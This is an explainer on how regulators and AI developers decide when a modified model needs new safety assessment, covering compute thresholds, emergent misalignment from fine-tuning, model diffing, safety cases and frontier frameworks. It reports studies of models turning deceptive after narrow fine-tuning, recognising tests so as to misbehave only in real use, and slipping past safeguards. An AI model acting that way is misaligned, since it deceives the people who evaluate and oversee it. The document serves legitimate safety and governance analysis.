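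During that training, R1-Zero's score on the 2024 AIME, a difficult mathematics competition for American school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. The finished R1 reached a rating of 2,029 on competitive programming problems, compared with 1,134 for the ordinary chat version of V3. Its gains on general knowledge tests were much smaller.

Measured in FLOP rather than chip-hours, the share is probably below 5%, because chips usually perform fewer operations per hour when a model is generating text than during pre-training, and reinforcement learning involves generating a lot of text. The share may be lower still under the Commission's counting rules, which could exclude the compute used to generate text.

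If another company had trained R1 from V3's public weights, the compute it used would have been far below the threshold of one-third of V3's training compute. Because DeepSeek trained R1 itself, R1 would presumably count as the same model as V3 under the Commission's lifecycle rule.

DeepSeek was also a downstream modifier. It trained several of Alibaba's and Meta's models on about 800,000 examples, most of them worked answers from an intermediate version of R1. The largest of these models was Meta's Llama-3.3-70B. The examples averaged about 5,400 tokens, so three passes through them come to roughly 13 billion tokens. That is less than 0.1% of the roughly 15 trillion tokens that Meta says it used for the original training. DeepSeek reports that the distilled models outperformed the ordinary chat versions of the same models. Kini and colleagues found that models distilled in this way lost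 much of their resistance to adversarial prompts. Together, these results suggest that a small amount of training can both raise capability and weaken safeguards.

| Change to an existing model | Estimated share of original compute | Measured result |
|---|---|---|
| Insecure-code training of DeepSeek-V3.1 | 0.00004% | Alignment 3.1 and 4.4 points out of 10 below the secure-code version in two runs |
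| Distillation of R1's answers into Llama-3.3-70B | 0.09% | Better performance than Meta's chat version |
| Reinforcement learning for R1-Zero | 3.6%, in chip-hours | AIME score up from 15.6% to 77.9% |
| Commission's criterion | More than 33% | An outside company probably becomes the provider |

#### Why a fixed fraction becomes more lenient

Developers also keep finding ways to get more capability from the same compute. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in December 2026 that algorithmic progress had dominated recent growth in capabilities. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) reports that most of the Claude models Anthropic released that year took less than 10²⁶ operations to train, including some that advanced the frontier. According to the forum post *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), Anthropic has clarified that this figure includes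 reinforcement learning and other post-training. A model can therefore be among the most capable of its time and still fall below the compute threshold for a frontier model under California's SB 53.

Kaplan's statement is about the compute used for whole models, not the compute used to modify them. It is also a company's account of its own products. But it fits outside estimates. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), which put the results of many tests on one scale, estimated that algorithmic efficiency improves about sixfold a year.

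At that rate, a developer could match an existing model's capabilities with a third of its compute after a little over seven months (6 to the power of 0.61 is about 3). By then, the compute the Commission treats as marking a significant modification would be enough to train an equally capable model from scratch. The estimate is an average, and a small company may not have the best methods. Even so, a threshold tied to the compute the original developer used will allow larger changes each year.

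Compute still matters, and Kaplan calls it "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. But DeepSeek's results are hard to reconcile with the idea that a change using less than a third of the original compute will have only a minor effect on capability.

### What compute is still good for

Compute has practical advantages over a behavioural test as a legal threshold. A company can estimate the compute it will use before it starts, from the size of the model and the amount of data, and can plan its training to stay below the limit. An official can check the estimate against records of how many chips the company used and for how long. With a behavioural test, the company would get the result only after it had spent the money on training, and might then discover that it had become a provider.

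Chance could also decide the outcome of a behavioural test. In Schreiber and Goldstein's experiments, three models became misaligned in one run but not in the other. Two companies that made the same change to the same model could therefore have different legal duties under a behavioural test, but they would have the same duties under a compute rule.

The best argument for compute is that the Commission uses it to allocate duties, not to predict harm. Several of those duties concern the training itself, such as documenting it, summarising the new data and respecting copyright. The amount of training is a sensible measure for these duties, because a company that adds five trillion tokens has far more to document than one that adds 5,400 short examples.

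The argument is weaker for the duties on systemic risk, which exist to prevent harm. Companies and regulators can also disagree about compute figures, but those disagreements are probably easier to settle than disagreements about whether a model has become more deceptive.

### Measuring the change in behaviour

The Commission's science service, the Joint Research Centre, has published an alternative by outside researchers. *A Framework to Categorise Modified General-Purpose AI Models as New Models* (Pacchiardi, Burden and colleagues, 2025) proposes testing the original and modified models and measuring how much they differ. The same test would apply whoever made the change, which is not true of the Commission's rules. The European Commission (2025) has said that the collection containing this study informed its guidelines, but the framework does not represent the Commission's official position.

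#### Comparing capability profiles

The researchers' preferred method gives each model a capability level in each of four broad cognitive domains. Testers base the levels on how well the model handles tasks of increasing difficulty, then add up the differences between the two models' levels.

Suppose a model's levels in four domains are 5, 4, 6 and 3 (invented numbers), and fine-tuning changes them to 5.5, 4, 5 and 3.2. The differences are 0.5, 0, 1 and 0.2, and their sum, 1.7, is the distance between the models. A regulator could instead use only the largest difference, which is 1. Pacchiardi and colleagues prefer the sum because it reflects changes in every domain. The distances for successive modifications also add up to the total distance from the original model, provided that each domain's level keeps moving in the same direction.

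#### Comparing individual answers

The other method asks both models the same multiple-choice questions and measures how often they agree, including when they make the same mistakes. Two good models will often agree simply because both are right, so the metric, called CAPA, corrects for the agreement one would expect by chance:

CAPA = (observed agreement − expected agreement) ÷ (1 − expected agreement)

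A score of 1 means that the models always make the same choice, and 0 means that they agree no more often than two independent models of the same accuracy would. For example, if both models answer 80% of four-option questions correctly, they would agree on about 65% by chance. If they actually agree on 90%, the score is about 0.71. The full version uses the probability that each model gives to every option. A simpler version works without these probabilities, which some online services don't disclose, but it is less informative because it uses only each model's final choice.

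CAPA and capability profiles can give different results. A modified model may get different questions right while its overall level stays the same, which would lower its CAPA score but leave its profile unchanged. Its profile could also change considerably while most of its answers stay the same, if it answers exactly as before up to a certain difficulty and then does much better on harder questions. Pacchiardi and colleagues favour profiles because general-purpose models are defined by their breadth, and because the choice of questions affects CAPA more.

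#### What these measurements can miss

That preference is a serious limitation for safety. A capability profile describes what a model can do, not what it tends to do. Pacchiardi and colleagues recognise that a model's tendencies, and therefore its risk, may change while its capabilities stay the same, but they leave measuring tendencies to future work. A model that kept its skills but became deceptive could have almost the same profile as the original. CAPA might also miss the change unless its questions covered deceptive behaviour.

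Adding one safety score would help, but it would not be enough. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) tested 104 fine-tuned versions, made by training eight models on 13 datasets. Scores on the eight questions from the original research on emergent misalignment tracked the overall amount of change well. But 68% of pairs with nearly the same score differed by more than 0.20 in at least one specific behaviour, most often deception. One dataset produced a score of zero even though deception had shifted by 0.31.

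The setting of a test also affects its result. In *Conditional misalignment* (2026), researchers fine-tuned models on insecure code mixed with examples of helpful and harmless behaviour. DeepSeek-V3.1 then appeared aligned on the standard questions, whatever the share of insecure code. But when a system prompt set a coding context, misaligned answers became more common as that share increased. The results for GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were similar. A company that tested only ordinary conversation could have approved a model that misbehaved when used for coding.

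Tests can also raise false alarms. In Vishnubhotla and colleagues' study, some of the incoherent answers were single letters from a model fine-tuned on multiple-choice questions. The automated judge marked many of these as unsafe. A regulator relying on that judge would have wrongly concluded that the model had become less safe, when it had become less capable.

#### Setting a threshold and paying for the tests

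Both methods need a threshold, but Pacchiardi and colleagues do not suggest one. They consider it a policy choice that should draw on data about how many modified models would exceed each possible threshold. The threshold could not be zero, because even an unchanged model gives varying answers when its output is partly random. A company that wanted to avoid new duties could also favour benchmarks on which its model's results had barely changed.

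Pacchiardi and colleagues say direct testing could be "moderately burdensome". Regulators could reduce the burden by reusing the capability tests that the same research group proposes for deciding whether a model is general-purpose. A small developer modifying a model would still need the original model's test results, or need to test both models itself.

The framework therefore also covers proxies that are easier to measure, including compute, money, the amount and variety of data, and the strength of the modification. Researchers would validate these separately for each common method. For quantisation, they might store several models at eight, six and four bits, measure how each model's capability profile changes, and test whether the number of bits predicts the change. If it does, a regulator could set a limit on the number of bits based on what change in capability is acceptable.

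Pacchiardi and colleagues list compute as a measure that does not apply to quantisation, even though Kadadekar's tests showed that quantisation can sharply reduce refusals. They point out that adding skills to a model is much harder than removing them, so the same amount of compute can have very different effects depending on its purpose. They know of no technique that puts a reliable limit on how far a given amount of fine-tuning can change a model's behaviour, and doubt that one will appear soon.

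Their validation procedure could at least show which proxies work for capability. To find out whether any of them works for safety, researchers would have to run the same experiments and also measure refusals, deception and other tendencies.

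## Arguing that a new version is as safe as the old one

Measuring how far a model has changed does not show that the changed model is safe. A developer that wants to rely on its earlier safety work also needs an argument that leads from the old version to the new one. Written out, it has three premises and a conclusion:

1. The old version was safe enough for its stated use.
2. The new version has the same use and differs from the old one only in known ways.
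3. Those differences do not affect the evidence that the old version was safe.
4. Therefore the new version is safe enough for that use.

### Objections to the premises

A critic of the first premise can say that the old version's tests were poor or covered only the dangers known at the time. If so, the argument for the new version's safety has the same gaps. The developer's best reply is the old version's record in use, the equivalent of an aircraft's service experience. A year of use by millions of people can reveal problems that no test would. But it mainly reveals harms that users notice and report, and someone who uses the model to help carry out a cyberattack won't report it.

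Lee and colleagues give the example of a developer who argues that a new diagnostic tool is safe because hospitals have safely used a similar one for two years. The two tools have the same model architecture and data checks, and only the interface has changed. The researchers warn that such analogies become weaker the more the two systems differ. Even a new interface could matter, for example if it no longer shows doctors how uncertain a diagnosis is.

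The second premise is ambiguous, because a developer knows what it did to the model, such as which data it added, but may not know what the model now does differently. In *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing*, Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues (2026) compared two revisions of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite and found several undocumented differences. For instance, the share of answers containing tables had risen from 0.7% to 13.9%. This change is harmless, but a customer who assumed that Google had documented every change would have been wrong. Companies that build on another developer's model are in a worse position, because the supplier may update it without telling them. The best reply to this objection is that a developer can look for differences in the finished model instead of inferring them from the training.

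The third premise is the weakest, because even harmless training data can make a model refuse less often. The developer can reasonably reply that it will repeat every test whose result might have changed and keep the other results. But the repeated tests are new evidence of safety, and only the choice of tests and perhaps the pass mark come from the old assessment. The old version's results support the new version's safety only where someone can explain why the change could not have affected them. For example, if the clinic assistant's software gives it no way to order prescriptions, retraining the model does not change that.

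### The EU's "similarly safe or safer" test

The *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, a voluntary EU code from July 2025, contains the fullest existing rule for such arguments. Experts including the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio drafted its Safety and Security chapter, which sets out when a provider may treat a model as "similarly safe or safer" than an earlier one. The European Commission says the chapter is relevant only to the few companies whose models carry systemic risk.

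The provider applies the test to one systemic risk at a time. Every provider that signs the Code must consider at least four: help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, loss of human control, large-scale cyberattacks, and harmful manipulation. For each risk, the earlier model must first qualify as a "safe reference model" by meeting three conditions:

- It was on the market before the chapter came out, or the provider has fully assessed it, found its risks acceptable and sent the AI Office a report.
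- The provider knows enough about its design, capabilities, tendencies and safeguards. The Code assumes this for a provider's own models. For another company's model, it assumes this only if the provider has the weights and everything else it would need for a full assessment.
- There are no other reasonable grounds to believe that its risks are unacceptable.

The first condition is lenient because it allows older models that nobody assessed under the Code. The third offers some protection, but a company that never examined an old model closely will have few grounds for concern about it.

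The provider then compares the new model with the reference in three ways:

- **Risk scenarios.** It must not reasonably foresee a materially different way in which the harm could come about.
- **Benchmark results.** On relevant lightweight benchmarks, the new model must score no higher than the reference, within a negligible margin of error. (A high score here means more dangerous capability.) The provider may disregard minor gains that don't materially increase the risk.
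- **Known differences.** No known difference in design, capabilities, tendencies, available tools or safeguards could foreseeably increase the risk to a material extent. There must also be no other reasonable grounds to believe that the risk has materially increased.

The provider must allow a safety margin for measurement errors and missing information. The Code also requires each comparison to be with a single older version, so a provider can't combine the most convenient results from several. Similarly, an aircraft manufacturer must choose one specific configuration as its baseline.

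If the new model passes, the provider does not have to arrange for independent outside evaluators to test it for that risk, or give such evaluators free access to it after release. The provider also does not have to publish a summary of its report on the model, and if the model passes for every identified risk, the provider does not have to make scheduled updates to that report. The provider must still identify the model's risks, evaluate the model internally, decide whether the risks are acceptable and justify its use of the test to the AI Office.

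#### One version that passes and one that fails

Suppose a provider has fully assessed a model and found its cyberattack risk acceptable. It then prepares two new versions. It fine-tunes the first for customer service in six more languages. The second has the same weights as the reference but can run code and use the internet for hours without supervision. (The examples and numbers are invented.)

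| What the provider compares | Customer-service version | Version with new tools |
|---|---|---|
| Risk scenarios | Unchanged: an attacker asks for advice or code | New: the model carries out the attack itself |
| Score on 2,000 written hacking tasks (reference: 41%) | 37% | 41% |
| Known differences | New languages, in which it refuses as often as before | Unsupervised use of code and the internet |
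| Result for cyberattack risk | Passes | Fails |

Chance could shift the difference between the first version's score and the reference model's by about three points, so the first version is very unlikely to be better at hacking than the reference model. It could still fail for harmful manipulation, because it can now write persuasively to speakers of the six new languages. The second version fails even though its score is the same, because the written tasks do not measure what it can do with its tools. The provider would have to look for outside evaluators.

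The Code's test is stricter than a comparison of scores, but its condition on differences covers only those the provider knows about. Outside evaluators are well placed to find the others, but a provider that passes the test doesn't have to use them. The Code partly compensates by requiring the provider's own evaluations to include open-ended testing for unexpected behaviour. The clause on "other reasonable grounds" could also help. For example, OpenAI's expert testers felt that the GPT-4o update was slightly off. A provider applying a test like the Code's would have had to consider whether that was a reason to fail the update.

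A reference model can later lose its status, for instance if new evidence suggests that its risks are unacceptable. The provider then has six months to find another reference or to complete everything it had skipped for the newer model.

### Transfer assurance for retrained components

Researchers at the University of York have proposed a method for machine-learning components in products such as self-driving cars and drones. After retraining, current practice would require a complete new safety assessment. Picardi, Hawkins and colleagues (2023), in *Transfer Assurance for Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems*, want engineers to keep part of the safety case fixed and reassess only the rest. Take their example of a speech recogniser trained on adult voices:

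1. The engineers build the recogniser and its safety case together. They follow an existing York method called AMLAS, which runs from defining the safety requirements through data, training and testing to deployment.
2. They go through the safety case for anything that would invalidate it if it changed, and build monitors to watch for such changes. Here, a monitor checks whether the speaker is an adult.
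3. The monitor raises an alert because children have started using the product. A developer who wants to improve the model can also start the process.
4. Experts judge how the change affects the safety case and record their reasons. Picardi and colleagues do not expect software to do this.
5. The experts choose a response. They might simply restrict the product to adults, which requires no retraining. If they do retrain, they plan the training and the reassessment together, so that the training disturbs as little of the safety case as possible.
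6. The engineers add recordings of children and retrain the model, perhaps keeping some of its layers frozen. They repeat only the relevant parts of AMLAS, then update the safety case and the monitors and release the new version.

Monitoring is harder when the product has no correct answer to compare its output with. Picardi and colleagues suggest checking the output against its context instead. For example, if a car on a British motorway reads a 30 mph sign, its location suggests that the reading is wrong.

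The sixth step is the difficult one. Picardi and colleagues acknowledge that it may be impossible to predict how even small changes to the data will affect a model, and that they did not yet have a strategy for partly reassessing a model trained in increments. Freezing layers gives only limited help, because the output of the frozen layers still passes through the retrained ones. The recogniser could therefore become worse at understanding adults, even though the frozen layers process sound exactly as before. This means the old accuracy results are no longer valid, though the old checks on whether the adult recordings had correct labels still are.

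### Safety cases that change with the evidence

A conventional safety case describes a product at one moment. Lee and colleagues propose a pattern for a safety case that developers revise with every update. The main claim in each revision is that the system "remains acceptably safe" after that update. To support this, the developer shows that it followed a controlled procedure and can return to the old version, that the new version does no worse on safety benchmarks, and that measurements from live use stay within limits the developer set in advance. Each piece of evidence is dated and linked to the version it came from.

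Software can do some of this record-keeping. *Composable Assurance for AI Alignment* (Zhao, 2026) breaks a safety case into machine-readable statements, each of which records a property, how it was measured, the result and the conditions under which it holds. A cryptographic fingerprint ties each statement to one exact model file. A retrained or quantised model would have a different fingerprint, so the old result could not carry over to it unnoticed.

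Zhao's system also has rules for what happens to a statement when a component changes. For example, a developer may know that a dataset contains no personal information. After a model is trained on that dataset, a yes or no is no longer enough, because models can memorise parts of their data. The rule therefore replaces the statement with one about resistance to memorisation, which the developer has to measure by attacking the model. If the results don't meet the developer's policy, the software blocks the release.

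Some of these rules rest on assumptions that need their own evidence. When two models vote on an answer, Zhao suggests giving the pair the lower of their robustness scores, so scores of 0.8 and 0.6 become 0.6. This is cautious only if the pair is never less robust than its weaker member. An automatic block also depends on someone having listed the right properties.

### Why a training run has no separable affected area

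Partial reassessment works for aircraft because engineers can often trace the effects of a change, such as the loads from a new wing, from part to part until they find no further difference, and then stop. The method can fail, as it did with MCAS, the flight control software on the Boeing 737 MAX.

Unlike an aircraft, a language model has no clear boundary between the parts a change affects and the rest. The same weights contribute to medical advice, jokes and refusals, and training on one of these can alter the others. Lee and colleagues conclude that safety arguments based on tracing effects through components cannot fully apply to large neural networks. The size of the change in the weights is also a poor guide to its effects. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) notes that fine-tuned models stay very close to the originals in their weights,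 yet fine-tuning on insecure code made some models misbehave on unrelated subjects.

The FAA committee suggested counting unresolved cases as affected. Under that proposal, every behaviour of a retrained model would be an affected area, and nobody can list all of a model's behaviours. Changes outside the weights can be easier to trace. For instance, a developer that replaces a filter can usually work out which requests and answers pass through it. For a retrained model, the developer has to look for the effects directly or rely on something the training did not change.

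### Testing both versions

The simplest way to argue that a new version is as safe as the old one is to rerun the old tests on it, which is called regression testing. This is practical to do for every update and can catch the loss of a known safeguard. The strength of the evidence from a good result depends on how many questions the tests include and what they cover.

Suppose the clinic's assistant refused 97 of 100 dangerous requests before an update and 94 of 100 after it. The difference is not statistically significant, so the update would satisfy a rule requiring only "no statistically significant degradation", the wording in Lee and colleagues' pattern for updates. But with only 100 requests, the results are also compatible with a true fall of almost nine percentage points, so the firm could easily miss a serious decline.

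A non-inferiority test avoids this by requiring the developer to rule out any fall larger than a margin it chose in advance. Lee and colleagues recommend one for comparing an AI system with whatever it replaces, and it would suit updates just as well. With a margin of two percentage points, and if both versions truly refused 97% of requests, the developer would need about 900 requests per version for an 80% chance of passing. Developers would then have a reason to run larger tests, instead of the smaller ones that make it easier to pass a rule based on significant differences.

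More questions on the same subjects would not reveal behaviour that nobody thought to test. Google DeepMind's *Building and evaluating model diffing agents* (2026) describes an AI agent that writes its own prompts, sends them to two models and looks for consistent differences. The agent compared Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite with Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and reported that the older model refused unsafe requests with a stock phrase, while the newer one sometimes complied and otherwise explained its refusals. A developer would want to know about such a change before carrying over any claim about refusals from the older model. The agent also raised few false alarms when the two models were identical.

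The agent did miss that researchers had trained a small model to assume that the user is a woman. It found other differences instead, such as shorter answers. Google DeepMind attributes this to the test model, whose training had side effects that were easier to notice. But real updates also have side effects, which could hide a more important change in the same way. Kempf and colleagues missed the same behaviour with their methods, and they consider such methods too little tested to serve as audits by themselves.

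### Comparing the internals of two versions

A developer with access to the weights can also compare the two models' internal activity, a method researchers call model diffing. One common tool, the crosscoder, records this activity as both models process the same text. It then learns a shared dictionary of features, which are patterns of activity that often correspond to a recognisable concept, and picks out those that only one model seems to have. Researchers can strengthen or weaken a feature to see how the model's answers change.

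Jiralerspong and Bricken (2026), in *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders*, used an improved crosscoder to compare Alibaba's Qwen3-8B with Meta's Llama-3.1-8B. Without being told what to look for, it found a feature in Qwen that controlled censorship and agreement with the Chinese Communist Party's positions. Because the method works on models with different architectures, a developer could use it even when a new version of a model comes from a new pre-training run. Jiralerspong and Bricken suggest that model diffing could have flagged GPT-4o's sycophancy before release, although nobody has shown this. In a simulation where they knew the real differences, their crosscoder found more of them but usually raised more false alarms. That is a sensible trade for a safety check if someone has time to investigate the alarms.

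Other recent results are also encouraging. Earlier crosscoders worked poorly on narrow fine-tuning, but *Delta-Crosscoder* (Kassem, Jiralerspong and colleagues, 2026) isolated the features responsible for the new behaviour in ten test models with one to nine billion parameters. *Diff Mining* (2026) compares the probabilities two models give to each possible next word, and could identify what a model had been fine-tuned for even when ordinary-looking data hid the purpose. *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin, 2026) compared several approaches on models with hidden behaviours. The best one succeeded in 11 of 12 settings, but none caught everything.

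Finding no differences in such a comparison is weak evidence that nothing has changed. *What we learned trying to diff base and chat models* (2025) reports that two other methods found many more features specific to the chat model than a crosscoder did on the same pair of models. A reported difference can also be misleading. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) describes an experiment in which changing how the tool was trained removed all the features exclusive to one model, which suggests that the tool had created some of them.

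Even a real difference may not come from the fine-tuning. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) describes training the feature dictionary in stages so that researchers can separate the effect of the new data from that of the changed model. Anthropic's Transformer Circuits Thread introduced this method in 2024 and notes that it works only for two versions of the same model and requires the training data.

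For now, comparing models' internals is more useful for challenging a safety claim carried over from the old version than for supporting it. A developer that finds a new feature linked to deception has good reason to stop and test again, but finding none is much weaker evidence that the claim still holds, particularly because most of the experiments used small models and behaviours that researchers had planted.

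### Safeguards outside the model

A developer can also base its argument on safeguards that the update does not change, such as filters, limits on who may use the model, and restrictions on its tools. Some of these remain reliable after an update because they depend little, if at all, on the model. If the clinic's software gives the assistant no access to the prescription system, that restriction applies however the model behaves. A filter on patients' messages is nearly as independent, because it checks the same messages whichever model answers them.

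An unchanged filter can let through more harmful answers when the model changes, so the developer needs to test the filter together with the new model. Suppose the old model answered 3% of dangerous requests and the filter blocked 90% of those answers, so that patients received harmful answers to 0.3% of the requests. If the new model answers 10% of such requests, the same filter lets through answers to 1%. If the new model also words its answers in ways the filter was not built to catch, and the filter blocks only 70% of them, patients receive harmful answers to 3% of the requests, ten times as many as before.

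More capable models may find ways around restrictions that worked on older ones. The Code requires providers to consider this when they set their safety margins, including the possibility that someone or something will disable or subvert a safeguard. Keeping the same restriction is good evidence that a new model is as safe as the old one only if the new model is no better at getting past it.

### When the newer version recognises tests

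Regression testing relies on both versions behaving in a test as they would in use, but a newer model may be better at telling a test from real use. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) gave 12 models 746 records, some from safety and capability tests and some from real use, and asked which were which. They scored each model by how often it rated a randomly chosen test record as more test-like than a randomly chosen real one. Guessing would score 0.5, and the models scored between 0.76 and 0.89.

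In all three families of closed models, the newest release scored highest. OpenAI's scores rose from 0.78 to 0.80 and then 0.83, and Anthropic's rose from 0.76 for Claude Haiku 4.5 to 0.89 for Claude Opus 4.6. Haiku is a smaller model than Opus, so size may explain part of Anthropic's increase.

This could mislead a developer. Suppose the old version misbehaves 5% of the time, both in tests and in real use. The new version misbehaves 10% of the time when it takes a situation to be real and never when it recognises a test. If it recognises half of the tests, it also misbehaves in 5% of them overall. The two versions look equally safe, but the new one misbehaves twice as often in real use.

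Li and colleagues measured whether models can recognise tests when asked, not whether they think about being tested unprompted or act on it. But they cite experiments in which researchers altered a model's internal signals of test awareness and its safety-related behaviour changed. Test awareness could also make a model behave worse in a test than in use, if it believes its actions in the test have no consequences.

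A developer can make its tests more realistic, but a later version may recognise those as well. The developer can also examine the model's internals. According to Jiralerspong and Bricken, Anthropic used model diffing to track how test awareness emerged during the training of Claude Sonnet 4.5. At the least, a developer could measure how well each version recognises the tests and report this alongside its scores. The Code already includes a model's ability to tell that it is being evaluated in its list of possible sources of systemic risk. If the new version is clearly better at recognising tests, the provider should treat that as a known difference and explain why equal scores still indicate equal safety.

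## What AI developers test again when they release an update

AI developers run some tests on every new version and keep the most expensive ones for versions they think have changed enough. In May 2025, OpenAI described its routine checks: automated tests of skills such as mathematics and coding, safety tests for dangerous answers, conversations between experienced staff and the model, and a trial with a small number of users. Only models that might be among the most capable of their time were also tested for severe harms, such as help with cyberattacks or biological weapons.

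The largest developers publish safety frameworks, which cover how they manage severe risks and when a changed model needs this fuller assessment. These frameworks serve roughly the same purpose for AI models as the classes of change do for aircraft, except that each company writes and applies its own.

### What triggers a full assessment

A framework can require a new assessment when training compute has grown by a set amount, a set time has passed, the model shows signs of greater capability, or the company wants to deploy it in a new way. The frameworks of Anthropic, Google and OpenAI rely mainly on signs of greater capability, and none now sets a threshold for compute growth.

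Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) has the most detailed test for later versions. Google fully assesses a new frontier model before first releasing it outside the company, except for some low-risk releases, such as those to a few trusted testers. Versions count as the same model if their basic abilities come mainly from the same foundational training run, much as under the European Commission's lifecycle rule. After a round of post-training, Google typically compares the new version with the last fully assessed checkpoint (a saved copy of the model). Staff consider the new version's origin and size, the kinds of input it handles and its scores on general benchmarks, and they may run short tests for dangerous capabilities.

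Under Google's rules, an updated model needs another full assessment only if it has meaningful new capabilities or performs materially better, and if Google also believes the gain could undermine its reasons for accepting the model's risks. Google calls such a change a "substantial modification". The AI Act uses the same phrase, but its definition also covers changes that make a system worse. In *Google raises security to level 2+ for 3 types of dangerous AI capability*, Rijo (2026) reports that the April edition of Google's rules was still the newest that Google DeepMind listed in September.

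OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets two capability thresholds, High and Critical, in each of three areas: biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. It covers any new or updated deployment that could plausibly reach a threshold whose risks an existing report on safeguards does not address. OpenAI gives these examples:

- every frontier model that it plans to release
- an agentic system (one that carries out tasks by itself) that substantially advances the frontier, even if only OpenAI's staff use it
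- a significant change in how it deploys an existing model, such as letting customers fine-tune it or publishing the weights
- an incremental update or distilled model with an unexpectedly significant increase in capability.

The third example doesn't require any change to the model. Once the weights are public, anyone can train the model to stop refusing requests and run it without OpenAI's filters, so an old report on those safeguards no longer applies.

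The fourth is hard to apply in practice, because OpenAI can discover an unexpected increase only by testing for it. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* from May 2026, which explains how the company complies with EU and Californian law, partly addresses this problem. OpenAI "may" run lighter evaluations when it releases an updated model or has reason to believe that a model's risks have changed. It must update a model's formal safety report, the Model Report, if something has materially undermined its reasons for accepting the model's risks. Possible causes include further training, new connections to OpenAI's other systems and a serious incident.

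Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) relies more on a regular schedule. Every three to six months, the company publishes a Risk Report on all its publicly released models and some internal ones. It also publishes a separate analysis when it releases a model it judges significantly more capable than any model whose main risks it has already analysed publicly. An internal model can also trigger an analysis if Anthropic determines that it could pose significantly greater risks from misalignment or automated research.

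Anthropic may wait until its next Risk Report to cover an update that it does not judge significantly more capable. Suppose one report describes the situation on 1 March and is published on 31 March, and the next is published six months later. A model released on 2 March would first appear in a Risk Report almost seven months after its release, although Anthropic also publishes system cards with new models.

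| Framework | Main triggers | Baseline | Who decides | What the company publishes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic (July 2026) | Three to six months, or a significantly more capable model | All models whose risks it has publicly analysed | CEO and Responsible Scaling Officer | Risk Reports, with redactions, and analyses of single models |
| Google (April 2026) | A new frontier model, or a later version whose gains could undermine the case for accepting its risks | Last checkpoint with a full assessment | Internal governance bodies, which it does not name | Aims to inform authorities if a model poses a material, unmitigated risk to public safety |
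| OpenAI Preparedness (April 2025) | A frontier model, a new kind of deployment or an unexpected gain in capability | Existing reports on capabilities and safeguards | Leadership, on the advice of a Safety Advisory Group | Results for major deployments |
| OpenAI Governance (May 2026) | Doubt about the reasons for accepting the risks, plus a check every six months | Last Model Report | OpenAI, with its Irish subsidiary's board overseeing EU risks | Details in system cards or other launch reports |

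### How Anthropic gave up its numerical triggers

Anthropic's policy used to be more precise. The October 2024 version required a comprehensive assessment after a fourfold increase in effective compute or six months of accumulated post-training improvements. Effective compute combines the amount of compute with the efficiency of the training methods, so doubling both would be a fourfold increase.

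The interval had been three months until then. Anthropic (2026) says on its policy page that it had finished its latest round of tests three days late and that the extra time had improved them. The three-month interval had led staff to favour frequent tests over thorough ones. Doubling it was a reasonable response, but it also meant that a model could undergo twice as much further training before its next comprehensive assessment.

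Anthropic rewrote the whole policy in February 2026. The current version replaces both triggers with a timetable for Risk Reports and a judgement about whether a model is "significantly more capable". By that February, Anthropic's test results had also become less clear. It concluded that month that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed a threshold for automating AI research, but said that ruling this out was becoming harder and required more subjective judgement than it liked. It had already promised a sabotage risk report for every future frontier model that clearly exceeded the capabilities of Claude Opus 4.5.

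The fourfold trigger had two serious weaknesses. Anthropic did not have to publish the figures an outsider would need to check it, and DeepSeek's reasoning model had shown how much capability a developer can add with little compute. A judgement about capability can take such gains into account, but two people with the same figures could easily disagree about whether a model was significantly more capable, whereas they would agree on whether effective compute had quadrupled.

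In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the research organisation GovAI is fairly sympathetic to the rewrite. It argues that, on balance, honesty about constraints is better than commitments that a company won't follow in practice. It also says the new policy's effect will depend on how Anthropic carries it out and how other companies react.

### What a capability trigger can miss

Capability triggers are sound for severe harms, because a model that can't help anyone build a weapon is safe in that respect even if it never refuses a request. OpenAI used this reasoning in April 2025, when it wrote that its models' limitations had so far given it confidence that they were safe to deploy in the areas it tracked. It therefore saw little need for extra safety measures when it fine-tuned, distilled or quantised a model that had not crossed a High threshold, unless it had reason to believe that capability had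 risen significantly.

Once a model has dangerous abilities, however, it matters if a new version refuses less, even if its capability stays the same. Suppose the new version is as good at hacking as the old one but refuses only half as many dangerous requests. It would not meet Google's test for a substantial modification, because it has gained no capability. Anthropic would not have to publish a separate analysis on the ground of greater capability. OpenAI's governance framework has the broadest trigger and could require an updated report, but one of the exemptions from its six-monthly check applies when a model's capabilities have not materially changed, and that exemption does not mention behaviour.

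Routine safety tests would probably catch so large a fall in refusals, but they could miss a smaller one or one that appeared only in unusual conversations.

This weakness has become more serious as models have improved. On 7 August 2026, after a few days of internal tests, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out Critical cyber capabilities in an upcoming model called Astra. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) says the company reached this conclusion the night before. The trigger worked, since the signal came before release. But for a model at that level, evidence that its safeguards work matters as much as evidence about its abilities, and every later version would need both.

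### What developers publish about a new version

A full safety report assesses a model from scratch. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), for example, assesses different kinds of misuse separately. Its section on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons covers Google's threat model, the results against its capability thresholds, tests by outside organisations, and whether the model recognised that it was being tested or deliberately underperformed.

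For smaller steps, developers often publish an addendum that refers back to an earlier card, as OpenAI did for GPT-5.2 in December 2025. OpenAI ran new tests on GPT-5.2 in areas such as forbidden content, resistance to jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's refusals) and dangerous capabilities, and compared many of the scores with those of GPT-5.1. It described the safety measures as largely unchanged, so readers had to go back to a document about another model to learn how those measures worked.

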